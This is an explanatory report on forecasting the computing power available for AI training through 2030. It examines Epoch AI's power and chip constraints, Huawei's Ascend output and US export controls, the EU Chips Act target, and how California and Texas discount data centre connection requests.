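In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI used these methods to examine whether the computation used in the largest training runs could keep quadrupling each year. For comparison, mobile phone use only doubled each year during its fastest growth, from 1980 to 1987. The largest runs in 2024 took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and six more years of fourfold growth would bring them to 2 × 10^29. Such a run would use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's, the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

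| Constraint | Largest run it would allow in 2030 (80% range) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Chip manufacturing | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP |
| Latency (unavoidable delays in the calculation) | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 FLOP |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would be the first limit, followed by chips. Its central estimate for the limit from chips alone was 9 × 10^29 FLOP, so removing the power limit would allow a run about four or five times larger.

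The power estimate started from roughly 40 GW of American data centre capacity. Growth of 15 per cent a year would bring this to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses, such as cloud storage and websites, would take 60 GW and leave 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of that and devote 80 per cent of its share to one run, which gives about 8 GW.

Small errors matter because the amount left for AI is the difference between two large numbers. AI would have about 60 GW if total capacity grew 20 per cent a year, but about 11 GW if it grew 10 per cent. The final range for a single run was correspondingly wide, at 2 to 45 GW.

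The study described the target as "likely" feasible and, in one place, "very likely", but the published ranges support less confidence. If the power range is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, its midpoint is 2 × 10^29, so there is about a 50% chance that power alone would allow the run. The same rough method gives about an 80% chance each for chips and data. The chance that every constraint would allow the run is then about a third if they are independent, and at most about 50% in any case.

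Epoch AI chose some cautious inputs. It left out data generated by AI models and assumed that power supply would grow no faster than utilities and analysts were forecasting. It may reasonably have thought the true odds were better than its ranges implied, but it did not quantify them.

The assumed growth rate matters as much as the constraints. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) multiplied 2.6-fold annual growth in spending by 1.35-fold annual growth in computation per dollar, which gives only 3.5-fold annual growth in computation. After six years, growth of 3.5-fold a year leads to 9 × 10^28 FLOP, and fivefold a year leads to 8 × 10^29.

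### The latency limit

Adding chips can't shorten a training run indefinitely. A model learns from its data in batches. Chips can share the work within a batch, but each batch adjusts the model before the next one starts, so the batches have to follow one another. Within each batch, the calculation passes through the model's layers in order, forwards to make predictions and then backwards to work out corrections. The shortest possible run therefore depends on three things:

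minimum training time = time per layer for one batch × number of layers × number of batches

The basic operation in a layer is a matrix multiplication. Epoch AI estimated that each one takes at least 13.7 microseconds in a server with eight chips: 4.5 for the calculation and 9.2 for the chips to exchange results. A layer needs four of these multiplications in each direction, so all eight take about 110 microseconds. Epoch AI used 120 in its example.

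It also assumed 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training data for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model). Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. With batches of 60 million tokens, the largest model a developer could train in nine months would have about 700 trillion parameters. Such a model would have around 900 layers, so each batch would take about a tenth of a second, and the training data would fill about 230 million batches. The whole run would take 6 × 10^31 FLOP, 300 times the 2030 target.

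Very large models have to be split across many servers, which adds delay. For a cluster of 300 million H100s, Epoch AI estimated the time per layer at 400 microseconds, which lowered the ceiling to 7 × 10^30 FLOP. The range in the table depends on the assumption, which Epoch AI calls speculative, that developers can increase batch size roughly in proportion to the cube root of model size. Larger servers or more direct connections between them would also raise the ceiling.

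The distance between data centres does little to limit the size of a training run. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel round an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, and each batch needs two trips. That allows about 240 million batches in 300 days, enough for a run of 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Bandwidth is a tighter limit. One modern network switch at each site would restrict the run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP, but adding switches and fibre costs little compared with the chips.

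### What happened to the forecast

In 2025 Epoch AI and EPRI, an American electricity research institute, estimated how much power the largest training runs would need if growth continued. They divided growth in computation, 4- to 5-fold a year, by growth in energy efficiency and in the length of runs. With mid-range values, 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15) gives power growth of about 2.8-fold a year. The full range was 2.2- to 2.9-fold, which led to Epoch AI's estimate of 4 to 16 GW for the largest run in 2030.

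This is an estimate of demand. Epoch AI did not model in detail whether anyone could supply the power, and it warned that the upper end might not be feasible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the range, which is not further evidence for it, and adds that nobody knows whether investment will continue at the level such growth requires.

The work with EPRI also changed two inputs to the 2024 calculation. It found that American AI data centres could plausibly exceed 50 GW by 2030, up from the earlier figure of 30 GW. But it also estimated that training uses only about a third of AI power, with experiments and services using the rest, whereas the 2024 study assumed one run could use 80 per cent of a company's supply. If the leading company has a third of the 50 GW and uses a third of that for training, it has about 5.5 GW for training, close to the 6 GW that the target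 run would need. A company could use more of its chips for one run for a few months, but its customers and researchers would have to wait.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, also found that the largest training runs were using about 2.5 per cent of the world's installed AI computing capacity. That capacity was growing 2.3-fold a year, but the runs were growing 4- to 5-fold. If capacity kept growing at the same rate, after five years one run would need about 40 per cent of it with fourfold annual growth in the runs, and more than all of it with fivefold growth.

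Longer training runs would ease the pressure only for a while. Epoch AI found that training time had been growing 1.4-fold a year and would reach about nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, waiting for better chips and methods makes more sense than continuing. The 2024 study had assumed three times Llama's 72 days, or about seven months, which is within that limit.

By late 2026, the supply of power and chips had grown faster than the study's central path, which implied about 9.5 GW of AI data centres in North America by the end of the year. The 99 sites that Epoch AI now covers have 20.4 GW, although some are outside North America. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, lists xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest known site, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. It could deliver about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, at 40 per cent utilisation and in 16-bit arithmetic.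 The 2024 trend line projected about 6 × 10^26 FLOP for 2026.

Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If the record kept doubling at that rate after Hyperion, one site would have the 16 million needed for the 2030 target by about spring 2029.

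The evidence on training runs is weaker. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in them has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent range of four- to sixfold. The largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is well above the trend line for 2025 but slightly below it for 2026. Most developers keep these figures secret, and outsiders' estimates may be too high. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

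So far, the study's estimate of what the industry could build looks too low, and the assumption that developers would put the extra capacity into ever larger single training runs looks doubtful. Spending has not been the obstacle. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has been growing fourfold a year. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, triple its 2025 spending, according to Epoch AI. The hardware for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would cost about $200 billion.

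Spending may not keep rising at this rate until 2030. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) found that OpenAI's projections implied slower growth in its computing power from about 2028. They calculated how this would affect forecasts of AI ability, measured by the length of software task an AI agent can complete. In their model, better algorithms come from experiments that also need computing power, so halving the growth in computing power halves the growth in task length.

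The model assumes that AI systems cannot speed up research without more chips. This assumption looks weaker now that Anthropic attributes much of its recent progress to better algorithms. If it holds, an error about computing supply leads to a much larger error in the forecast date. Agents that can complete month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability would arrive seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

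## Estimating how many AI chips can be made

Chip manufacturing set the second-lowest limit on the size of training runs in Epoch AI's 2024 study, after electricity. Governments try to change this limit directly, with export controls and subsidies. Planners can use estimates of chip output to check forecasts of data centre power. Each AI chip needs processors, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a package that joins them, and a shortage of any one of the three limits how many chips can be made.

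### From wafers to finished chips

A chip factory prints circuits onto wafers, which are discs of silicon usually 300 millimetres across, and cuts each wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. A packaging plant then mounts one or more processor dies and several stacks of memory on an interposer, a base with very dense wiring. Output follows in five steps:

1. Multiply the number of wafers by the dies per wafer and by the yield, the share of dies that work.
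2. Divide the working dies by the number each chip needs.
3. Divide the supply of memory stacks by the number each chip needs.
4. Compare both results with the number of packages the packaging plant can assemble, and take the lowest of the three.
5. Multiply by the packaging yield, the share of packages that work.

The Ascend 910C, the Chinese company Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, has two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Dividing a wafer's area by 665 gives 106 dies, but rectangular dies don't fit neatly on a round wafer, and the standard edge correction lowers the count to about 80.

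Yield falls as dies grow because one flaw can ruin a whole die, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. If flaws fall at random, the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of flaws per square centimetre and A is the die's area in square centimetres. In Epoch AI's example, a 137-square-millimetre phone processor has a yield of 70 per cent, which implies about 0.26 flaws per square centimetre. At the same rate, an 800-square-millimetre die would have 2.1 flaws on average, and only 12 per cent of these dies would have none. One wafer would hold about 320 working phone processors or 8 working large dies. The formula somewhat underestimates the yield of large dies, because makers can often switch off a faulty part and sell the rest.

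Huawei has responded by shrinking its dies. Its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. If the rate of flaws stayed the same, the smaller dies would raise the yield from 18 to 35 per cent and roughly double the area of working silicon from each wafer.

### A worked example

An imaginary company makes a chip like the 910C, with two processor dies and eight memory stacks. It has 10,000 wafers a month. Its yield is 30 per cent, which an analyst at Mizuho Securities estimated for the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). One package in five fails, as Epoch AI assumes for Huawei.

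| Input | Supply in a year | Packages it allows | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 2.88 million working dies | 1.44 million | 1.15 million |
| Packaging | 1.2 million packages | 1.2 million | 960,000 |
| Memory | 6 million stacks | 750,000 | 600,000 |

The company can finish 600,000 chips, and more wafers would not help because memory is the limit. Doubling the memory supply would raise output by only 60 per cent, to 960,000, because packaging would then be the limit. Raising the packaging yield to 90 per cent would increase output to 675,000 without any more memory, since each failed package wastes eight good memory stacks.

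Memory stacks, which contain eight or more dies, also have their own yields. If each layer has a 98 per cent chance of working, about 85 per cent of eight-layer stacks will work, but only 78 per cent of twelve-layer ones.

Memory shortages affect American companies too. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will use 52 per cent of the world's HBM in 2026, and recent reports suggest that Nvidia may put less memory in a future flagship chip because supplies are tight. Packaging plants face a different problem because packages are getting bigger. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, plans to increase package size from 5.5 times the largest possible die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. By area alone, a 300-millimetre wafer has room for 15 of the smaller packages or 5 of the larger. Each large package does more computing, but a forecaster who assumes a fixed number of packages per wafer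 will overestimate the number of chips.

Companies rarely publish die yields, dies per wafer or packages per wafer, so Epoch AI estimates them from chip specifications and analysts' reports. Errors in any of these estimates carry through to its totals.

### Why new factories start slowly

A chip factory takes four to five years to build, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU’s strategy for microchips* (2025), so a plant approved in 2025 may not start production until 2030. Output then rises gradually because the owner installs machines in stages and engineers need production runs to find the causes of defects. Huawei, for example, plans to stack processor dies in several generations of phone chips before trying the technique on a large AI chip in 2030.

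A planner who multiplies a factory's year-end monthly rate by twelve will overestimate its output for that year. The Chinese memory maker CXMT was starting about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, and the research firm SemiAnalysis expected 30,000 a month by the end of 2026. Twelve months at the higher rate would be 360,000 wafers. But Epoch AI allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip, so only wafers started by the end of July would become finished chips in 2026. If the monthly rate rises steadily, about 86,000 wafers would be started in those seven months, and at most 25,000 more would carry over from late 2025. In Epoch AI's model, accounting for the gradual increase and the five-month delay cuts the estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

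### The dispute over Huawei's output in 2025

On 12 June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei's production capacity for Ascend chips "for 2025 will be at or below 200,000" (quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*; also reported in Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). He expected most or all of the chips to go to companies in China, and warned against "a false sense of security".

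Other estimates were much higher. Mizuho's analyst had predicted in May that 700,000 would ship, and the Wall Street Journal reported plans to deliver more than 800,000, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025). In September, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues put the year's total at 805,000, including 653,000 of the 910C, in SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025). They called the figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark". Epoch AI later estimated 800,000.

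Other estimates were lower. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, cites people familiar with Huawei's plans who expected 300,000 to 400,000. He also attributes an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips to SemiAnalysis, but that estimate doesn't match SemiAnalysis's September article. The article gives a figure of 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026, assuming Huawei could get only Chinese memory.

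Differences in definition alone do not explain the gap. Capacity should be higher than output, but here it is only a quarter of it. Counting only the 910C still leaves 653,000 chips. Counting dies instead of chips widens the gap, because 805,000 chips of this mix contain about 1.46 million dies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also used the 200,000 figure, for advanced chips such as those in AI training or smartphones. It can hardly have included phone chips, since Huawei sells tens of millions of phones.

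Stockpiled foreign dies could explain the whole difference. TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei, which bought them through a shell company to get around American export controls. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B. Even if nearly half of those were two-die 910Cs and a fifth of all packages failed, Huawei would have needed only about 2.8 million dies for 2024 and 2025 combined. It could therefore have made every Ascend in those two years with TSMC's dies. If Kessler meant chips with Chinese-made dies, the figure of 200,000 may have been right, or even too high.

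Whether the estimate was right depends on the output of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. McGuire thinks SMIC may have made few or none of the dies in the 910B and 910C, and a teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, most of which would have to wait for memory.

Their article has some inconsistencies on this point. In one passage, it estimates that Huawei's total for 2025 would be 1.175 million chips if there were no memory shortage, which is fewer than SMIC's dies alone would allow. It also states that 20,000 wafers a month would yield "millions" of Ascend dies a month, but 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies of that size, even if every one works. That wafer capacity would be consistent with millions of dies a year.

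Kessler's figure of 200,000 must include chips with foreign parts, because 200,000 910Cs need 1.6 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and China's CXMT had barely begun to ship any. Huawei relied on foreign memory. Chinese buyers had acquired about 13 million stacks, including 7 million from Samsung in the month between the announcement of American restrictions in December 2024 and their enforcement. At eight stacks per chip, 13 million would be enough for 1.6 million 910Cs before packaging losses, so the memory supply did not rule out an output of 805,000.

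The official figure was probably about four times too low as a forecast of how many Ascends Chinese customers would receive, but it may still have been a fair estimate of what China could make without TSMC. The close match between 805,000 and 800,000 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI uses the same figure for the memory stockpile and takes other inputs from SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI also warns that its chip sales figures are often significantly uncertain. Kessler gave no new figure in his prepared testimony of July 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*.

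### Huawei's output in 2026, by source of memory

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips. Epoch calculated how many chips each supply of memory could support and added up the results. In the last column below, a 910C counts as about 0.81 of an H100 and a 950 as 0.51.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
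| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 | 350,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

These add up to about 890,000 H100-equivalents, close to the 880,000 that Epoch AI reports.

For the 910C, Epoch AI assumed that Huawei had received 80 per cent of the 13 million stockpiled stacks, or 10.4 million. Earlier production had used about 7.6 million, including those lost in failed packages. The remaining 2.8 million would make 350,000 packages, of which 280,000 would work. Memory smuggled in 2025 had left enough of the stockpile unused to make another 150,000.

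The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI derived them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. But smuggled memory accounts for only about 230,000 of the 1.5 million chips. The figure of 750,000 chips with slower memory comes from a news report of Huawei's plans, so it is closer to a target than a forecast.

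Patel and colleagues had predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Their figure for chips with Chinese HBM, 250,000 to 300,000, is close to Epoch AI's 240,000. The totals differ mainly because Huawei designed a chip that does not need HBM. Patel and colleagues had judged slower memory unsuitable for leading models. Huawei uses it in a chip for the first stage of answering a request, when the model reads the input, because that stage depends less on memory speed. An estimated maximum based on the scarcest part can therefore be too low if engineers find a substitute, even an inferior one.

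### Why a chip count misleads

Huawei's 1.5 million chips would be a quarter of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. But Nvidia's chips would have the computing power of 23 million H100s, and Huawei's would have less than 4 per cent of that, or at most 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges.

Counting chips also overstates Huawei's growth. The count rises 86 per cent, from 805,000 to 1.5 million. With the mix of models Patel and colleagues give for 2025, computing power rises by only about half, because the 950 has a lower rated speed than the 910C.

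Counting chips in H100-equivalents can overstate or understate how useful they are. On paper, a 910C is about 80 per cent as fast as an H100, but McGuire reports that researchers at the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek measured 60 per cent. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's, and DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascend chips even with Huawei's engineers on site. Nvidia's H20, a slower chip for the Chinese market, counts as 0.15 of an H100, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes it as arguably better than the H100 at running AI models for users.

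According to Epoch AI, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but the reason for the gap would change. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, a gap of nearly 200-fold. By 2028, it has 11 times as much usable HBM and gets 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, a gap of about 100-fold. Controls on memory would then matter less than they do now, and controls on the machines that make advanced processors would matter more.

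### What the estimates imply for export controls

The United States has barred exports of its more capable AI chips to China since October 2022. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200. McGuire writes that this was partly because officials feared Huawei was becoming a serious competitor.

If Huawei could make only 200,000 chips a year, their combined computing power would equal that of at most about 160,000 H100s. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, so selling China 200,000 of them would more than double that supply. A low estimate of Huawei's output is therefore a reason to keep the export controls, at least for anyone who wants to limit Chinese computing power.

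An estimate of 800,000 strengthens the case for sales, because the controls would be costing American firms revenue while Huawei grew anyway. The controls also push Chinese developers onto Huawei's chips, and Epoch AI thinks their feedback could improve Huawei's software. China has also retaliated by cutting off exports of rare earth minerals and magnets. Lutnick said the United States had to resume some Nvidia sales to restart those shipments.

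Supporters of controls can accept the same figure of 800,000 and point out that reaching it depended on foreign dies and memory. They can then argue that the government should enforce the rules better and extend them. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had unlimited HBM, and they want tighter controls on memory and the tools for making it.

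McGuire's case for controls holds whichever estimate for 2025 is right. He calculates that Huawei produced less than 3 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia if it made 400,000 chips, and about 5 per cent if it made 800,000. Nvidia's figures for Huawei are higher, but The Wire China notes that they still put Huawei far behind. McGuire warns that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce domestically in any year until at least 2028 or 2029. Those chips would provide more than three times the computing power that Epoch AI estimates Huawei will produce in 2026.

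So far, sales seem to have been much smaller. Kessler confirmed in July 2026 that Chinese firms had bought some H200s, but spoke of "very few shipments", according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) by FDD, a Washington think tank that considers even limited sales a serious risk. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported that Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a hearing in January that the chips would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, while the White House's top technology adviser defended the policy.

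Officials choosing between controls need to know where Huawei's parts came from more than they need an exact count. If SMIC made most of the dies in 2025, stopping further purchases from TSMC will achieve little. If TSMC made most of them, Huawei's supply of processors depends on how quickly SMIC can replace a stockpile that Patel and colleagues expected to run out by mid-2026.

### The European Union's 20 per cent target

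The European Union wants to produce 20 per cent of the world's cutting-edge and sustainable chips, by value, by 2030. Its main instrument is the Chips Act of 2023, which supports research and lets governments subsidise new types of factory. The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, concluded in 2025 that the Act was very unlikely to be enough. It cited a forecast, made by the research company IDC for the European Commission, that the EU's share would reach only 11.7 per cent.

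The auditors found that the target used the wrong baseline. The Commission had put the EU's share at 10 per cent in 2020, but that was the share of the whole chip industry's revenue earned by companies headquartered in the EU. The target defined cutting-edge chips as those below 5 nanometres (a label for a generation of manufacturing technology). In 2020 no factory in the EU could make anything below 22 nanometres, so the true starting point was zero.

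The forecast of 11.7 per cent has the same weakness. According to a footnote in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), IDC's study counts only the revenue of EU-based companies, including makers of equipment and materials. Sales by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, raise the share, but production at a TSMC factory in Germany would not. The forecast is therefore poor evidence about how many chips Europe will make.

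But the auditors also had evidence from individual projects. Reaching the target would mean roughly quadrupling EU production capacity by 2030, yet only four of the 13 new factories that might qualify for subsidies under the Act had approval, and the Commission expected three of those four to reach full output in 2029. Only two of the 13 were for cutting-edge chips, and the chipmaker behind them had put both on hold. Factories take four to five years to build, so later approvals would hardly help.

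Funding was also insufficient. The Act was meant to mobilise at least €86 billion by 2030, but ASML had estimated in 2022 that it would take about €63 billion to keep a share of 8 per cent and €251 billion to reach 20 per cent.

In its reply, the European Commission (2025) credited the Act with more than €80 billion of investment in manufacturing. It said the investment would help maintain the EU's market share, "or maybe even" increase it. The auditors had asked for an urgent "reality check" by the end of 2025. The Commission accepted this only in part, and promised to reassess the 20 per cent target by June 2026.

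That month, the European Commission (2026) put the EU's share of the world chip market at 9 per cent. *The European Chips Act* (Lotito, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, cites a projection that EU manufacturing capacity will grow 38 per cent by 2030. World capacity should grow about as fast, which would leave the EU's share at about 8 per cent. A Commission official told Science|Business that the world market had doubled in a few years and that the Act had kept Europe's share from falling, which would have required European sales to double too.

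It's also unclear who would buy the extra chips. European companies surveyed by the Commission in 2022 expected most demand to be for chips of 65 to 90 nanometres, which are far from cutting-edge. Lotito notes that the Commission's evaluation of the Act still contained no systematic estimate of European demand. Intel has scrapped a planned €30 billion factory in Magdeburg, Germany. In its proposal for a new Chips Act, the Commission keeps the 2030 target but expects the first EU plant for leading-edge chips with advanced packaging to begin pilot production between 2030 and 2033.

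## Turning data centre connection requests into expected demand

Utilities learn about most new data centres from connection requests, in which a developer asks for a certain number of megawatts at a certain place. By August 2026, developers had requested 1,066 GW for American data centres, according to an analysis by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie cited in TechRadar's *How do you know what's real?* That is about 83 per cent of the capacity of the country's utility-scale power stations. Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to only about 28 per cent of the requested power.

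A planner has to estimate what fraction of these sites developers will finish, and what fraction of its connection capacity each finished site will use. Planners use these fractions, called derating factors, to convert requested capacity into expected demand.

### Why requests exceed what developers build

Requesting a connection costs very little. In Texas, a company could join the queue by filling in an information form, according to Texas Public Radio's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (2026). Land brokers and shell companies can join without a customer or even a site, hoping to sell the land once it has a connection. Karl Rábago, a former Texas utility commissioner, told Utility Dive that "you'll buy queue positions all day long" when holding a place in case you need it is worth more than the place costs.

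Serious developers also file more requests than they need. They don't know which utility can deliver power soonest, so they ask several and drop the slower ones. Astrid Atkinson, a former Google engineer who runs the grid software company Camus Energy, put requests at five to ten times the number of data centres under construction. She said that even Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google propose several times more projects than they are likely to need.

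Utilities struggle to identify duplicate requests because developers conceal their identities with vaguely named companies and non-disclosure agreements. In 2025, Great River Energy, a Minnesota cooperative, knew of 11 proposed campuses in or near its territory, but only Meta's had started construction. Its planning director suspected that some were duplicates but had no good way to tell which.

Utilities have their own reasons to accept high numbers, because they have a legal duty to serve new customers and regulators let them earn a return on what they build. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025) made this argument to PJM, the largest American grid operator, which covers much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. The additions that PJM's utilities requested to the forecast for 2030 had risen from about 33 GW to 60 GW in one year.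 The office has an interest too, since it represents the household customers who would pay for unused power lines, but it also pointed out that each utility applied its own standard for which projects to include.

Most utilities expect less data centre demand than the connection requests add up to. EPRI, the electricity research institute, surveyed 25 large utilities in September 2024. Ten of them had data centre requests equal to at least half of their current peak load, but none of the ten expected data centres to exceed 35 per cent of peak within five years. To forecast demand, about 30 per cent of the utilities surveyed accepted the requested amounts and adjusted only for a gradual build-up in load, while another 30 per cent reduced the amounts according to how far each project had progressed.

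### California's calculation

The California Energy Commission, the state agency that forecasts electricity demand, has published its discounts in full. According to the California Energy Commission's *Supporting Document for the 2025 IEPR Forecast* (2026), seven utilities had reported 23,278 MW of data centre requests by December 2025. The method has four steps:

1. Sort the requests into signed agreements, active applications and early inquiries.
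2. Multiply each by 67 per cent, because finished data centres draw less than the connection they asked for.
3. Multiply the result by a confidence level, the share of each group that the commission expects developers to complete.
4. Spread the growth over the years in which the sites are likely to fill up.

The commission treats Silicon Valley Power, the city utility of Santa Clara, separately and counts all 1,038 MW of its requests at full confidence. The table excludes those requests from the other groups. Quantities are in megawatts, and some columns are off by 1 MW because of rounding.

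| Group | Requested | After 67% utilisation | Planning forecast | Local reliability case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed agreements | 4,442 | 2,976 | 2,083 (70%) | 2,976 (100%) |
| Active applications | 9,391 | 6,292 | 2,076 (33%) | 3,146 (50%) |
| Inquiries | 8,406 | 5,632 | 0 (0%) | 563 (10%) |
| Silicon Valley Power | 1,038 | 695 | 695 (100%) | 695 (100%) |
| Total | 23,278 | 15,596 | 4,855 | 7,381 |

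The planning forecast therefore includes about 21 per cent of the requested megawatts, and the local reliability case about 32 per cent. Both figures are for 2040 and exclude roughly 1,000 MW of existing data centre load.

The commission's illustration applies the 33 per cent to all 9,587 MW of applications, including Silicon Valley Power's, and gets 2,120 MW. The published total can be reproduced only by calculating Silicon Valley Power separately, which adds 350 MW to the planning forecast. The commission treats it separately because projects that drop out there are soon replaced, so the total is predictable even though the individual projects are not.

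Some of these factors are better supported than others. The 67 per cent comes from Silicon Valley Power's experience with working data centres and is the upper end of what it has observed. The confidence levels are the commission's judgements, formed after it asked utilities about completion rates, withdrawals and duplicates. The commission acknowledges that California has only a short record of connecting large data centres. Raising the confidence level for applications from 33 to 43 per cent would add about 630 MW to expected demand, nearly as much as the total expected from Silicon Valley Power.

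A single cluster of projects can also noticeably change a forecast. Valley Electric Association reported 2,600 MW of applications for sites in Nevada that would connect to California's grid. These applications add about 575 MW to the planning forecast, or 12 per cent of its growth.

The planning forecast assumes that each site takes seven years to reach full load. The local case uses the utility's own schedule where there is one. Sites without a signed agreement don't start for three to five years, so the commission moved the start date of some applications from 2025 to 2028. In both cases growth levels off after the mid-2030s, because the method counts only projects that have already contacted a utility. The 2040 figure is not a ceiling, since it leaves out anything that developers propose later.

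### Why two uses need two forecasts

State agencies use the planning forecast to decide how much generation California needs and to plan its main transmission lines. Utilities and the grid operator use the local reliability case to plan substations, distribution networks and local lines. The commission wants local equipment to be large enough even if more projects go ahead than it expects.

The arithmetic is another reason to use two forecasts. A 100 MW application adds 22 MW to the planning forecast (100 × 0.67 × 0.33), but the site will draw about 67 MW if the developer builds it and nothing otherwise. A substation sized for 22 MW would be too small in the first case and unnecessary in the second.

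Across a whole state, the successes and failures partly cancel out. For 100 such applications, if all are independent, the expected load is 2,211 MW and the standard deviation is about 315 MW, or 14 per cent of the expected load. Real applications are less independent, because a fall in AI investment would stop many at once, so the statewide total is less certain than this standard deviation suggests.

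### What Texas learned from its own record

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, had to start from much weaker evidence than signed contracts. Its rules changed after a 2023 state law on transmission planning, requiring it to accept projects without a signed agreement if a utility officer vouched for them in a letter. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of such projects in the forecast for 2030 rose from 92 to 281, partly because 17 utilities responded in 2025, compared with seven the year before.

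ERCOT then ran a back-test, a comparison of earlier forecasts with what had happened. Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025), in *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*, reported three results:

- New large loads due between 2022 and 2024 started about 220 days late on average.
- Data centres due in those years drew 49.8 per cent of the load they had requested.
- Of the load that officers had vouched for and that was due in 2024, 55.4 per cent was in service by February 2025.

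ERCOT used these results to set discounts, which differed by purpose. *2025 RTP Load Update* (Haesler, 2025) gives the transmission planning discounts, which the state regulator approved in June 2025. The table shows how much of a 100 MW data centre request ERCOT counted in each case.

| Use of the forecast | Assumed delay | With a contract | With only an officer's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on whether there is enough generation | 180 days | 49.8 MW | 27.6 MW |
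| Transmission planning | None | 100 MW | 27.6 MW |
| ERCOT's own income from fees | 365 days | 49.8 MW | about 10 MW |

The 27.6 MW figure is 100 MW × 0.554 × 0.498. ERCOT replaced the 55.4 per cent with 20 per cent for its own budget, because overestimating electricity sales would leave it short of money. It counted contracts in full for transmission lines, since an underestimate there could leave a paying customer without power.

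The discounts cut the forecast of 2030 peak demand from 208 GW to 138 GW, according to *Texas Hits New Peak Demand Record, but Supply Constraints will Limit Growth* by the consultancy Ascend Analytics. Ascend itself expected 120 GW.

The 55.4 per cent may reflect lateness more than cancellation. Suppose that due dates fell evenly through 2024 and every project arrived exactly 220 days late. About 56 per cent would have been in service by the end of February 2025, with no cancellations. Real delays vary, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that the reports on generation, which apply both the delay and the 55.4 per cent, may discount for the same lateness twice. The transmission version avoids this by dropping the delay, but it still treats late projects as though they will never arrive, which matters more in longer-range forecasts.

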